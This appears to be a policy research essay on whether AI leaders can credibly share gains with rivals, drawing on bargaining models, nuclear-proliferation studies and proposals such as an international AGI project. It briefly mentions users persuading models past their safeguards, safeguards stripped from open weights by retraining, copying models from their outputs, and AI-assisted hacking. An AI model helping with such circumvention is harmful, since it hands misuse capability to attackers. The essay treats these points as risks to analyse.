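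A more informative test would be a binding pledge by competing companies to share at least half of the winner's profits with beneficiaries they could not choose later. Researchers could compare the companies' behavior before and after signing: how long they tested new models, how much computing power they used for safety, and whether they rushed to release a model when a rival did. The argument that sharing slows commercial races would be much weaker if nothing changed even though the companies expected the pledge to be kept. It would also be weaker if the pledge attracted several capable new competitors.

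For states, the most persuasive evidence would be a case in which a government slowed a strategic AI project after receiving a secure share of a rival's gains, while the military threat it faced stayed the same. If it slowed only after also receiving security guarantees or a say over the rival's technology, that would suggest the money alone was not enough.

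## Can a promise to share be believed?

Most formal models of AI races assume that a winner who has promised to share will do so. But a leader makes the promise while it needs its rivals to slow down, and by the time it has to share, it may no longer need anything from them. Rivals who foresee this have a reason to keep racing.

### The commitment problem

War destroys so much that both sides would usually do better to agree on terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments may fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because each has a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one will later gain by breaking it. Governments can face this problem even if they understand each other perfectly and both want peace, because no court can hold them to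 the bargain.

Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no one to enforce a deal, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't punish it. A laggard that gives up its AI project in return for a promise to share takes a similar risk if the leader's victory would be permanent.

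A government can also fear a rival's growth without expecting an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way once Russia was stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large a shift in power must be for bargaining to break down. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, and waiting would raise the rising state's chance of winning by Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now whenever:

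Δ × (1 − d) > d

If AI would raise the leader's chance of victory from 50% to 100%, Δ is 0.5, and the laggard prefers war unless the war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would probably destroy much more. But racing does less damage than war, so a laggard that would never attack might still refuse to stop its AI project.

A rising state could try to pay in advance by handing over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to take less in the future than it could win by force. An AI leader has the same difficulty, because the gains it would later want to keep could be many times larger than its present income.

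Fearon suggests that the rising state might solve this problem by transferring some of the sources of its new strength. European governments once did this with territory, letting rivals make compensating gains so that those rivals had less reason to attack. In AI, the sources of strength include chips, models and knowledge of how to train them.

### A pact to share knowledge

In a working draft, Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine when sharing knowledge could hold a bargain together. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The model has two states, one of them ahead by a known number of discoveries. Each period runs as follows:

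1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Each discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser bears a cost.
4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

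Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to win. Discoveries also bring benefits before either state wins. The states split the benefit of any knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final, decisive discovery for itself. If either side breaks the pact, they return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only technology it has already tested.

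Stafford and Trager consider a race in which research has a 40% chance of yielding a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of ending the race. Winning brings a benefit of 1 per period, and losing brings a harm of 4. The pact holds if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact because the laggard is too weak a threat to justify what the leader would give up.

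The pact also depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails however far behind the laggard is. The laggard would accept it even if it were just one discovery behind, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it prefers not to share. Sharing proceeds could therefore undermine a deal to share knowledge. If both states had already promised to look after the loser, the leader would have less reason to give the laggard technology in exchange for restraint.

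The gap between leader and laggard matters less if AI brings only small benefits before the decisive discovery. A laggard that is far enough behind then gives up on its own. If those benefits are very large, no pact is possible, whatever the size of the gap, because both sides gain too much by breaking it.

A pact to share can sometimes hold without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The pact can still hold if the end of the race is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because the laggard then expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader agrees to share one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This can also work, but if the leader is unlucky and makes no discoveries for a while, it may have nothing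 left to share, and the pact may end because the laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating.

### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays the laggard in money. The laggard again stops its research, but now it learns nothing while the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens. As the laggard becomes less likely to catch up, the leader is willing to pay less to keep it out of the race. Eventually the leader can stop paying without any danger that the laggard will restart its research.

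The laggard would want to resume racing just before that point. The leader would foresee this and stop paying a little earlier, which would give the laggard a reason to resume earlier still. If both sides follow this reasoning back to the beginning, they never sign. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Sharing knowledge avoids both problems. The laggard receives it gradually, and each transfer keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The leader therefore has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

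Paying cash can still work, sometimes where sharing knowledge does not. It works best when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can then expect payments for a long time before its threat fades. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably many steps away. AI is now advancing quickly, which counts against cash. But if transformative AI is close, a pact to share knowledge may not last long enough to be worth keeping either.

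The model does not cover access through a developer interface. Such access would probably work more like cash, since the laggard could use the leader's AI systems without learning how to build them, and the leader could withdraw access. This would not hold if a system were good enough to do AI research for the laggard.

Sharing knowledge is the most credible kind of sharing, but it also spreads dangerous capabilities. The promise stays credible because the laggard remains able to build a dangerous system of its own. Sharing money is safer, but a promise to do so becomes less credible as the leader pulls ahead.

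In the model, sharing technology does the world very little harm, because shared technology never causes an accident and no terrorist group or third country can get hold of it. Real recipients might leak what they received or use it badly. A leader could share only older knowledge, as the pact requires, but open-weight models are already just months behind the frontier, so old models would be a poor incentive. A laggard would probably want chips and training methods, which would also help it most if it went back to racing.

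Stafford and Trager leave war and sabotage out of their model, and they assume both sides can agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge. They suggest that in practice the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. The model is better evidence that such a pact is possible than that the United States and China could sign one.

### Deals before anyone has won

Rivals may find it easier to agree on how to divide the gains before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, compares such a deal to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire.

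Suppose two states are racing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Each is averse to risk and values a share of the prize at the share's square root, so a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. A state with probability p of winning expects a value of p from the race. A guaranteed share of p² is worth the same to it, since the square root of p² is p.

At even odds, each state would accept as little as 25% of the total, leaving a surplus of 50% to divide. If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it needs 81% and the other needs 1%, so the surplus is only 18%. The table compares these results with Moorhouse's own example, in which states care about the order of magnitude of their resources, and the winner gets 10,000 units while the loser is left with one.

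| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Laggard's minimum share | Surplus with square-root values | Surplus in Moorhouse's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even if one state is already ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance, which gives a surplus of 32% with square-root values. News next year is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 65%. The surplus would then be 9.5% or 45.5%, an average of 27.5%. The leader has some reason to hold out for better terms, but in theory the laggard could offer it enough of today's larger surplus to sign now.

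These results depend on the governments being averse to risk. Two governments that valued each additional unit of resources equally would have no surplus to divide, whatever the odds. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might even prefer the gamble.

The deal also becomes hardest to keep once the uncertainty that made it attractive is gone. In the square-root example, a winner that honours an even split gets a value of 0.71, compared with 1 if it takes everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources may be worth more than a 20% chance of all of it, but that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

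Moorhouse considers several ways to make the winner keep its promise to share. The two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright and each can punish small violations by the other. This arrangement resembles Stafford and Trager's pact, and it would fail if one side could secretly build a decisive weapon. The powers could also agree on terms for a limited period, but a power that expects new talks may race to strengthen its position before they begin.

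More speculatively, each government could give AI systems the authority to carry out the deal, or to punish a breach, even if that government later changed its mind. The two governments could also build a joint military force under AI control to enforce the terms. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods could work, but thinks officials may find the AI-based ones too strange to trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding, which would help extortionists.

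People who make early deals may also sign away too much before they know what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Moorhouse suggests limits on how much anyone can commit and rules for cancelling badly judged deals. Such rules would protect people from mistakes, but they could also give the winner an excuse not to pay.

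Some readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of Moorhouse's argument, preferred other bargains. One wanted the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together, with both countries having influence. There would then be no separate winner who could break a promise, but each government would have to trust that the system worked as agreed. Another reader wanted the two countries to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus that people knew how to make it safe.

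### Making a broken promise costly

Companies in the same country can use courts to enforce promises to share. Even a pledge that binds either every competitor or none depends on a court that the winner has to obey. The law may also be poorly suited to promises to share windfalls. Moorhouse notes that in most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income they expect from a contract that does not yet exist.

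Company shares partly avoid this difficulty because their owners already have a claim on future profits. Bostrom argues that well-established property rights may be more reliable than new rules written for AGI. If the United States seized an AGI company from its foreign shareholders, their governments could respond by seizing any data centres the company had on their territory. That threat would be strongest while the company depended on those data centres. If the American government could replace them within months, it might accept the loss.

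In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Many of their doubts also apply to a promise to share. A penalty for breaking the promise could look enormous today but be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. New leaders might also take over, or the existing ones might become more aggressive once they had overwhelming power.

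Early generosity doesn't make a promise to share believable. A government that planned to cheat would also be willing to make expensive payments now, because they would protect it from attack until it was strong enough to stop paying. Damage to its reputation might deter it a little, but a state that dominated the world would need other countries' trust much less.

Patell and Guest see more potential in escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. They identify three difficulties. If the United States gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat. The deposit has to be worth more than the gains from cheating. And a country with very powerful AI might take the deposit back by force.

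One answer to the first difficulty is to keep many AI chips in other countries and let the United States use them remotely. The arrangement could continue indefinitely, and a host country could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. If the host destroyed them as soon as it noticed the breach, the United States would have to attack it and its rival at the same time to avoid the loss.

Making the deposit large enough is harder. A winner that broke a promise to split evenly would gain half of everything, so the deposit would have to be worth at least that much to it. Few governments would leave half of their future wealth under foreign control. Smaller promises are easier to secure. In the square-root example, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning would accept 1% of the total, and a deposit worth slightly more than that would make the winner pay.

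Patell and Guest also point out that real rivals are uncertain and may doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, that it would abuse one, or that the advantage would last. Several safeguards, each weak on its own, might then reassure these rivals enough to avoid a war, even if the safeguards could not guarantee their safety.

### Time to respond to cheating

Punishment works only if the other side discovers a breach while it can still respond. A laggard can easily see whether a payment has arrived, but checking that the other side has no secret AI project is much harder for both sides. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), most other checks would probably require locating AI chips.

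*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret push to catch up would take only 5.74 months.

In Gan's example, the two countries can keep cooperating as long as catching up would take at least 6.89 months, which holds until month 18.9. With less warning, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, would last five years. These dates come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest a pause would last longer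 if it also limited the growth of computing power.

Sharing could strengthen or weaken such a pause. Each country must gain at least as much from the pause as the monitoring costs, so a payment to the country that gains less could keep it in the agreement. But giving the follower chips could shorten the warning time. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Stafford and Trager's model, however, a follower that is closer behind can make the leader more willing to keep a deal.

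Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based only on verification could become unstable if states thought a rival might suddenly abandon them. Chips with built-in limits might make that harder, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

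*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. It argues that cooperation is still possible, because a race to superintelligence could be so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as the other did. States would then need reassurance more than the threat of punishment, but reassurance would not be enough if either still preferred to win alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

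### A project that several governments can stop

A joint project could give other countries control over things the leader needs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, proposes one modelled on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay AI companies to do the project's work and would ban frontier training outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models. Other members could buy the remaining 23%, but companies and individuals who bought it would get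 no votes.

The United States could make most decisions alone. But releasing model weights, deploying a system or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the founders would also encrypt the weights and each hold a part, so that any four could keep the weights locked.

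These safeguards address the commitment problem more directly than a promise to pay, because they would make it hard for the United States to take over the project and keep everything for itself. They are less reliable once the system is running, because someone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them or disable the kill switch.

The proposal would also do less to reassure countries outside the founding group. A country that stopped training frontier models would receive equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but it would hold no part of the encrypted weights. MacAskill would encourage China to join but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. China, the rival whose restraint matters most, would therefore have the least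 power to enforce the deal.

Another weakness of MacAskill's draft treaty is its timing. It is an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They might therefore negotiate just after power had shifted towards the United States. The founders could still use their keys as leverage, but most other countries would have little to bargain with. MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

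### Evidence that a promise is credible

A leader's promise to share is credible if the recipient could respond to a broken promise without the leader's help, and the response would leave the leader worse off than if it had kept paying. This must hold even if the leader stops paying the day after winning. A company that still has to obey courts might meet this test. No existing proposal clearly meets it for a state with a permanent military advantage, unless the promised share is very small or other countries still control something the state needs.

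The recipient's behaviour would also be evidence of whether it believed the promise. A government that let inspectors count its chips would be showing trust. One that took the money and expanded its AI project would probably be expecting the payments to stop. For foreign shareholdings, the price of insurance against expropriation would show how far investors trusted the host government.

Rivals would have the most reason to believe a promise to share if the leader kept sharing after its lead had grown, when it could have stopped without much risk. A few small payments during a close race would give them much less reason to believe it.

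## Can benefits be passed on without dangerous capabilities?

A rival has more reason to believe a promise to share technology than a promise to share money, because having the technology lets the rival respond if the giver stops sharing. But the technology may also enable the rival to do great harm. Governments have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, when they began helping each other build nuclear reactors while trying to prevent each other from building bombs. Political scientists still disagree about how much this assistance spread nuclear weapons, partly because they have measured different kinds of assistance.

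### Reactors in return for restraint

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. American secrecy had already failed to keep the technology in one country, since the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, although it became more important as an inspector and adviser than as a supplier of uranium. The United States also signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied many of them with research reactors, fuel and training.

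Nuclear power and nuclear bombs require much of the same technology. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few percent for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, another bomb material, which a country can extract from used fuel in a reprocessing plant. A country that has a power reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant can make electricity without having a ready source of bomb material.

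The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned Eisenhower's offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can come close to building a bomb without violating the treaty.

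According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the United States has tried for decades to keep both technologies from even its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the leading group of nuclear suppliers to stop selling them to states that did not already have them, but the group could not agree. The Obama administration fell back on attaching conditions to some of its agreements with individual countries. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes another approach: suppliers would guarantee a country fuel so that it had less reason to make its own.

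### How India got its plutonium

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, which started running near Bombay in 1960. The United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Many Indian scientists had trained in North America, and by the mid-1960s India had built its own reprocessing plant, using a chemical process that American scientists had made public in the 1950s.

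China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first atomic bomb two years later. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion so it could claim to have kept its promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for their nuclear sales.

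None of these suppliers had given India a weapon design or an enrichment plant. India combined a civilian reactor with trained people and published chemistry, and did the most sensitive work itself. India would probably have taken longer without foreign help, but one case can't show how much longer, or whether most countries in its position would have done the same.

### Three ways of measuring nuclear help

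In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. One explanation is that reactors and trained staff make a weapons programme cheaper, so a government needs less provocation to begin one.

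Matthew Fuhrmann found that even nuclear help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, was associated with a higher chance that the recipient would seek weapons. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated nuclear cooperation agreements by type and found the same association for those about nuclear energy.

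Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found a similar link for aid from the IAEA. Countries that received its technical help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. The IAEA, which also inspects reactors, may therefore have helped some of its members work towards a bomb.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counts only "sensitive assistance", meaning help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of bomb-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries first received such assistance between 1958 and 1997. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, and a fourth, North Korea, tested one in 2006. Only six of the more than 140 other countries in the data had acquired the bomb by 2000.

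Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year, an increase of 711%. This estimate allows for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. It is imprecise because there were so few cases, and its standard error implies a range from roughly twice to 28 times as likely.

The histories of individual programmes make a large effect plausible. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for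 sensitive help in the 1960s, but both refused, and Egypt still has no nuclear weapons.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), Kroenig and three other researchers responded to Fuhrmann's article. Fuhrmann's study includes ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges, which Kroenig's own study leaves out. If countries that receive sensitive help also sign many ordinary agreements, a count of all agreements could make the ordinary ones look more dangerous than they are.

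### Power stations and weapons

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked instead whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. He lists 28 countries that had one but never actively pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. The power programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries, and only one of those, Argentina, already had a power reactor running.

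The table gives Miller's main comparisons. The first row covers all countries from 1954 to 2000, and the other rows cover countries that were seeking nuclear weapons.

| | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated progress | 14.8% | 51.5% |
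| US intelligence assessments that overestimated progress | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years in which the country faced US sanctions over its weapons programme | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row seems to support Fuhrmann, but countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. When Miller allowed for this, their odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher, but the difference was far from statistically significant. In seven of his nine models, power programmes were associated with lower odds.

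These results cannot rule out a moderate effect. The 0.51% in the table represents only about four weapons programmes. Miller accepts that his tests have limited power but points out that a strong link should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his were small and negative.

The three definitions also differ on India. Miller counts India as a country with a power programme, but his measure excludes research reactors, one of which produced the plutonium for the 1974 test. Kroenig's list of twelve recipients does not include India. Only Fuhrmann's measure directly covers the kind of help that led to the best-known failure of Atoms for Peace.

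### How dependence restrained some recipients

Miller's explanation for the weak link is political. A power programme gives a country useful skills, but it also attracts attention. Inspectors visit, and foreign intelligence agencies can watch large reactors and their suppliers. As the table shows, American intelligence was much less likely to underestimate weapons programmes in countries with power reactors, although it often exaggerated them. Suspicion causes problems when a programme is harmless, but it also gives other governments more time to act.

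A nuclear power programme also gives suppliers leverage, because they can withhold fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, officials in Taiwan discussed American demands about Taiwan's nuclear activities. Most said that Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

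In the 1940s, Sweden planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear energy. By 1963, its officials had concluded that running reactors on enriched uranium from the United States would be cheaper. That fuel came with American inspections, which made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb. The United States had kept the price low partly for this reason.

These countries were all friendly to the United States, which made pressure more likely to work, and Miller calls them easy cases for his argument. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington later waived them because it had other priorities. Both countries kept their weapons programmes.

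Governments imposed the restraints deliberately. In 1978 the United States began to require recipients of its nuclear exports to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Miller suggests that the fear of proliferation partly prevented what was feared, because it led governments to make civilian sharing safer. His results come from sharing with oversight, so they would be a poor guide to sharing without it.

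### What selection effects leave standing

A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to seek reactors, trained scientists and enrichment plants, so countries that receive nuclear help would be more likely to build weapons even if the help made no difference. Suppliers also choose whom to help. The Soviet Union helped China in the late 1950s partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one.

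Kroenig tried to deal with this in two ways. He first looked only at 18 countries while they had weapons programmes, all of which presumably wanted the bomb. Sensitive assistance still raised their yearly chance of getting one by 338%, although the plausible range runs from barely any increase to 17 times the original chance. He then matched countries that had received assistance with otherwise similar ones that had not, and found an increase of more than 1,200%.

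Matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. Two countries may have the same income, alliances and rivals, while one has a leader secretly determined to build a bomb. Suppliers may also choose partners they expect to succeed. Kroenig's exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. The direction of the effect is well supported, though, because his cases show suppliers providing designs and plants that recipients had been unable to develop.

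Selection could affect Miller's results in the opposite direction. A government planning a secret weapons programme may avoid building power reactors because they would attract inspectors. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all pursued weapons without a working power programme. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need to get a large foreign reactor soon to have a weapon by the 1990s. Iraq instead obtained enrichment technology, mostly unnoticed. Power programmes may look safer partly because the most determined governments pursued weapons without them.

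The evidence against sharing enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs is still strong despite these problems. The evidence against sharing ordinary power reactors is weak, at least where inspectors can visit and suppliers can cut off fuel. Research reactors and training fall in between, and the studies don't establish how dangerous it is to share them.

Kroenig and Miller also find that a recipient's own industry matters a great deal. Kroenig estimates that countries above a threshold of steel and electricity production were about 31 times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as those below it. A transfer that would be harmless in one country could therefore be decisive in another with more industry.

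### Ranking the ways to share AI

Sharing money transfers less capability than any other form of AI sharing. A recipient can spend the money on chips and engineers, but still has to find sellers and learn to use what it buys.

A company could use AI to develop a malaria drug or a hardier crop and then distribute the finished product. A laboratory that copied the drug would not gain the AI system that designed it, and cheap copies might even be welcome. But some products are themselves dangerous. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died from the radiation. The main drawback of sharing products is that the giver decides what to make, so a recipient country may not get what it most needs.

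Monitored access lets recipients choose their own uses while the model stays on the provider's computers. It resembles a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel, because it gives a country less reason to build its own and leaves the supplier able to stop. It can leak in several ways:

- **Bypassed safeguards:** Users sometimes persuade a model to help with requests that it should refuse.
- **Resold access:** A reseller can hide the real customers from the provider. Closing one account may only send them to another.
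- **Copying:** A developer can collect a model's answers and use them to train a model of its own. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. A copy may be weaker than the original, but the original provider cannot monitor it.

How much AI capability a country gains from hosting chips depends on who controls them. If an American company runs a data centre in Kenya and sells computing time to approved customers, it can observe some of what they do and stop serving them. If the Kenyan government owns the chips, it can train or run whatever models its engineers can build. Owners can also smuggle chips to another country or rent them out remotely to someone who could not legally buy them. A host government could also seize chips it doesn't own.

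A developer that releases a model's weights shares the whole model and cannot take it back. Others can then remove the safeguards through further training, at a small fraction of the cost of building the model.

This ranking depends partly on who might misuse what is shared. A terrorist group could do little with ten thousand advanced chips, which need a large building, a power supply and expert staff, but much more with a free model that runs on a few machines. A rival government with good engineers might gain more from the chips, since it can already download open models and wants to train better ones.

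| What is shared | What a small hostile group gains | What a rival state gains | Can the giver stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Very little, unless someone diverts it | A bigger budget for chips and staff | Future payments only |
| Finished products | Very little, unless the product is itself dangerous | The product, but not the system behind it | Future deliveries only |
| Monitored access | Help from the model if safeguards or customer checks fail | Productive use, and answers that can help it train a copy | Yes, apart from copies already made |
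| Chips abroad | Very little | The means to train and run its own models | Only if the giver still controls them |
| Open weights | A private model with removable safeguards | A working model that it can study and improve | No |

The table assumes that models remain tools that people have to direct. If a model could do most of an AI researcher's job, monitored access would transfer much more than it does now.

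### What an open release adds

A release adds danger only to the extent that it gives people abilities they could not already get. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, though the gap is somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability.

By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is almost three months behind the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's release therefore probably added little to what a capable attacker could already download, though it gave companies a cheap American alternative. A developer that released the weights of today's best closed model would add three months or more of progress at once.

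A general index is only a rough guide, because a model can be mediocre overall but unusually good at one dangerous task. Before releasing weights, a developer would need to compare the model with the best open alternative in hacking, biology and any other field where misuse could be catastrophic. Even a small improvement could matter if it let novices complete a task they couldn't complete before.

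If every developer released models just slightly better than the best open one, each could truthfully claim to have added very little, even though together they were quickly making open models more capable. A rule that compared each model only with its predecessor would allow every one of these releases, so a government that wanted to slow the process would need a limit based on absolute ability in dangerous tasks.

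### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

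This is evidence that, in practice, criminals can get hold of both open-weight models and models offered only through monitored access. Requiring customers to use a company's own interface does not keep a model away from criminals if they can buy someone else's account. But a provider can do more about resold access, by checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious use. No company can take these steps with an open model running on a criminal's own computer.

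The evidence is much less informative about catastrophe. Cheaper versions of familiar attacks can cause a great deal of damage, especially to hospitals and small businesses that don't follow good practice, without coming close to causing mass death. The centre could describe only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to notice. A rise in attacks after open models spread might have had other causes, such as better automated tools.

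The attackers needed only existing techniques, which AI made faster and cheaper to use. This is a modest problem where known defences work, but it would be much more serious in biology, where a lack of skill may prevent someone with the right materials from carrying out even a well-known method.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology. A few companies make them, large data centres are hard to hide, and a country that depends on foreign chips has something to lose if it breaks an agreement. Miller's findings therefore give some support both to sharing computing power under inspection and to having suppliers keep some of the most useful technology, as the exporters of reactor fuel did.

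Practical experience matters in both uranium enrichment and AI development. Uranium centrifuges spin at about the speed of sound, and Kroenig notes that inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq tried several enrichment methods without success. Training a frontier AI model also takes skills that written instructions may not fully convey, so sending engineers to help a rival could transfer more capability than publishing a paper.

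Miller credits detection and dependence with weakening the link between reactors and bombs, but these restraints barely apply to open model weights. Inspectors could visit a reactor at a fixed site, whereas a downloaded model can run on ordinary rented machines. The model's user does not depend on its developer the way a reactor's operator depends on a fuel supplier. A thousand groups can also use the same weights at once, which is impossible with a kilogram of uranium.

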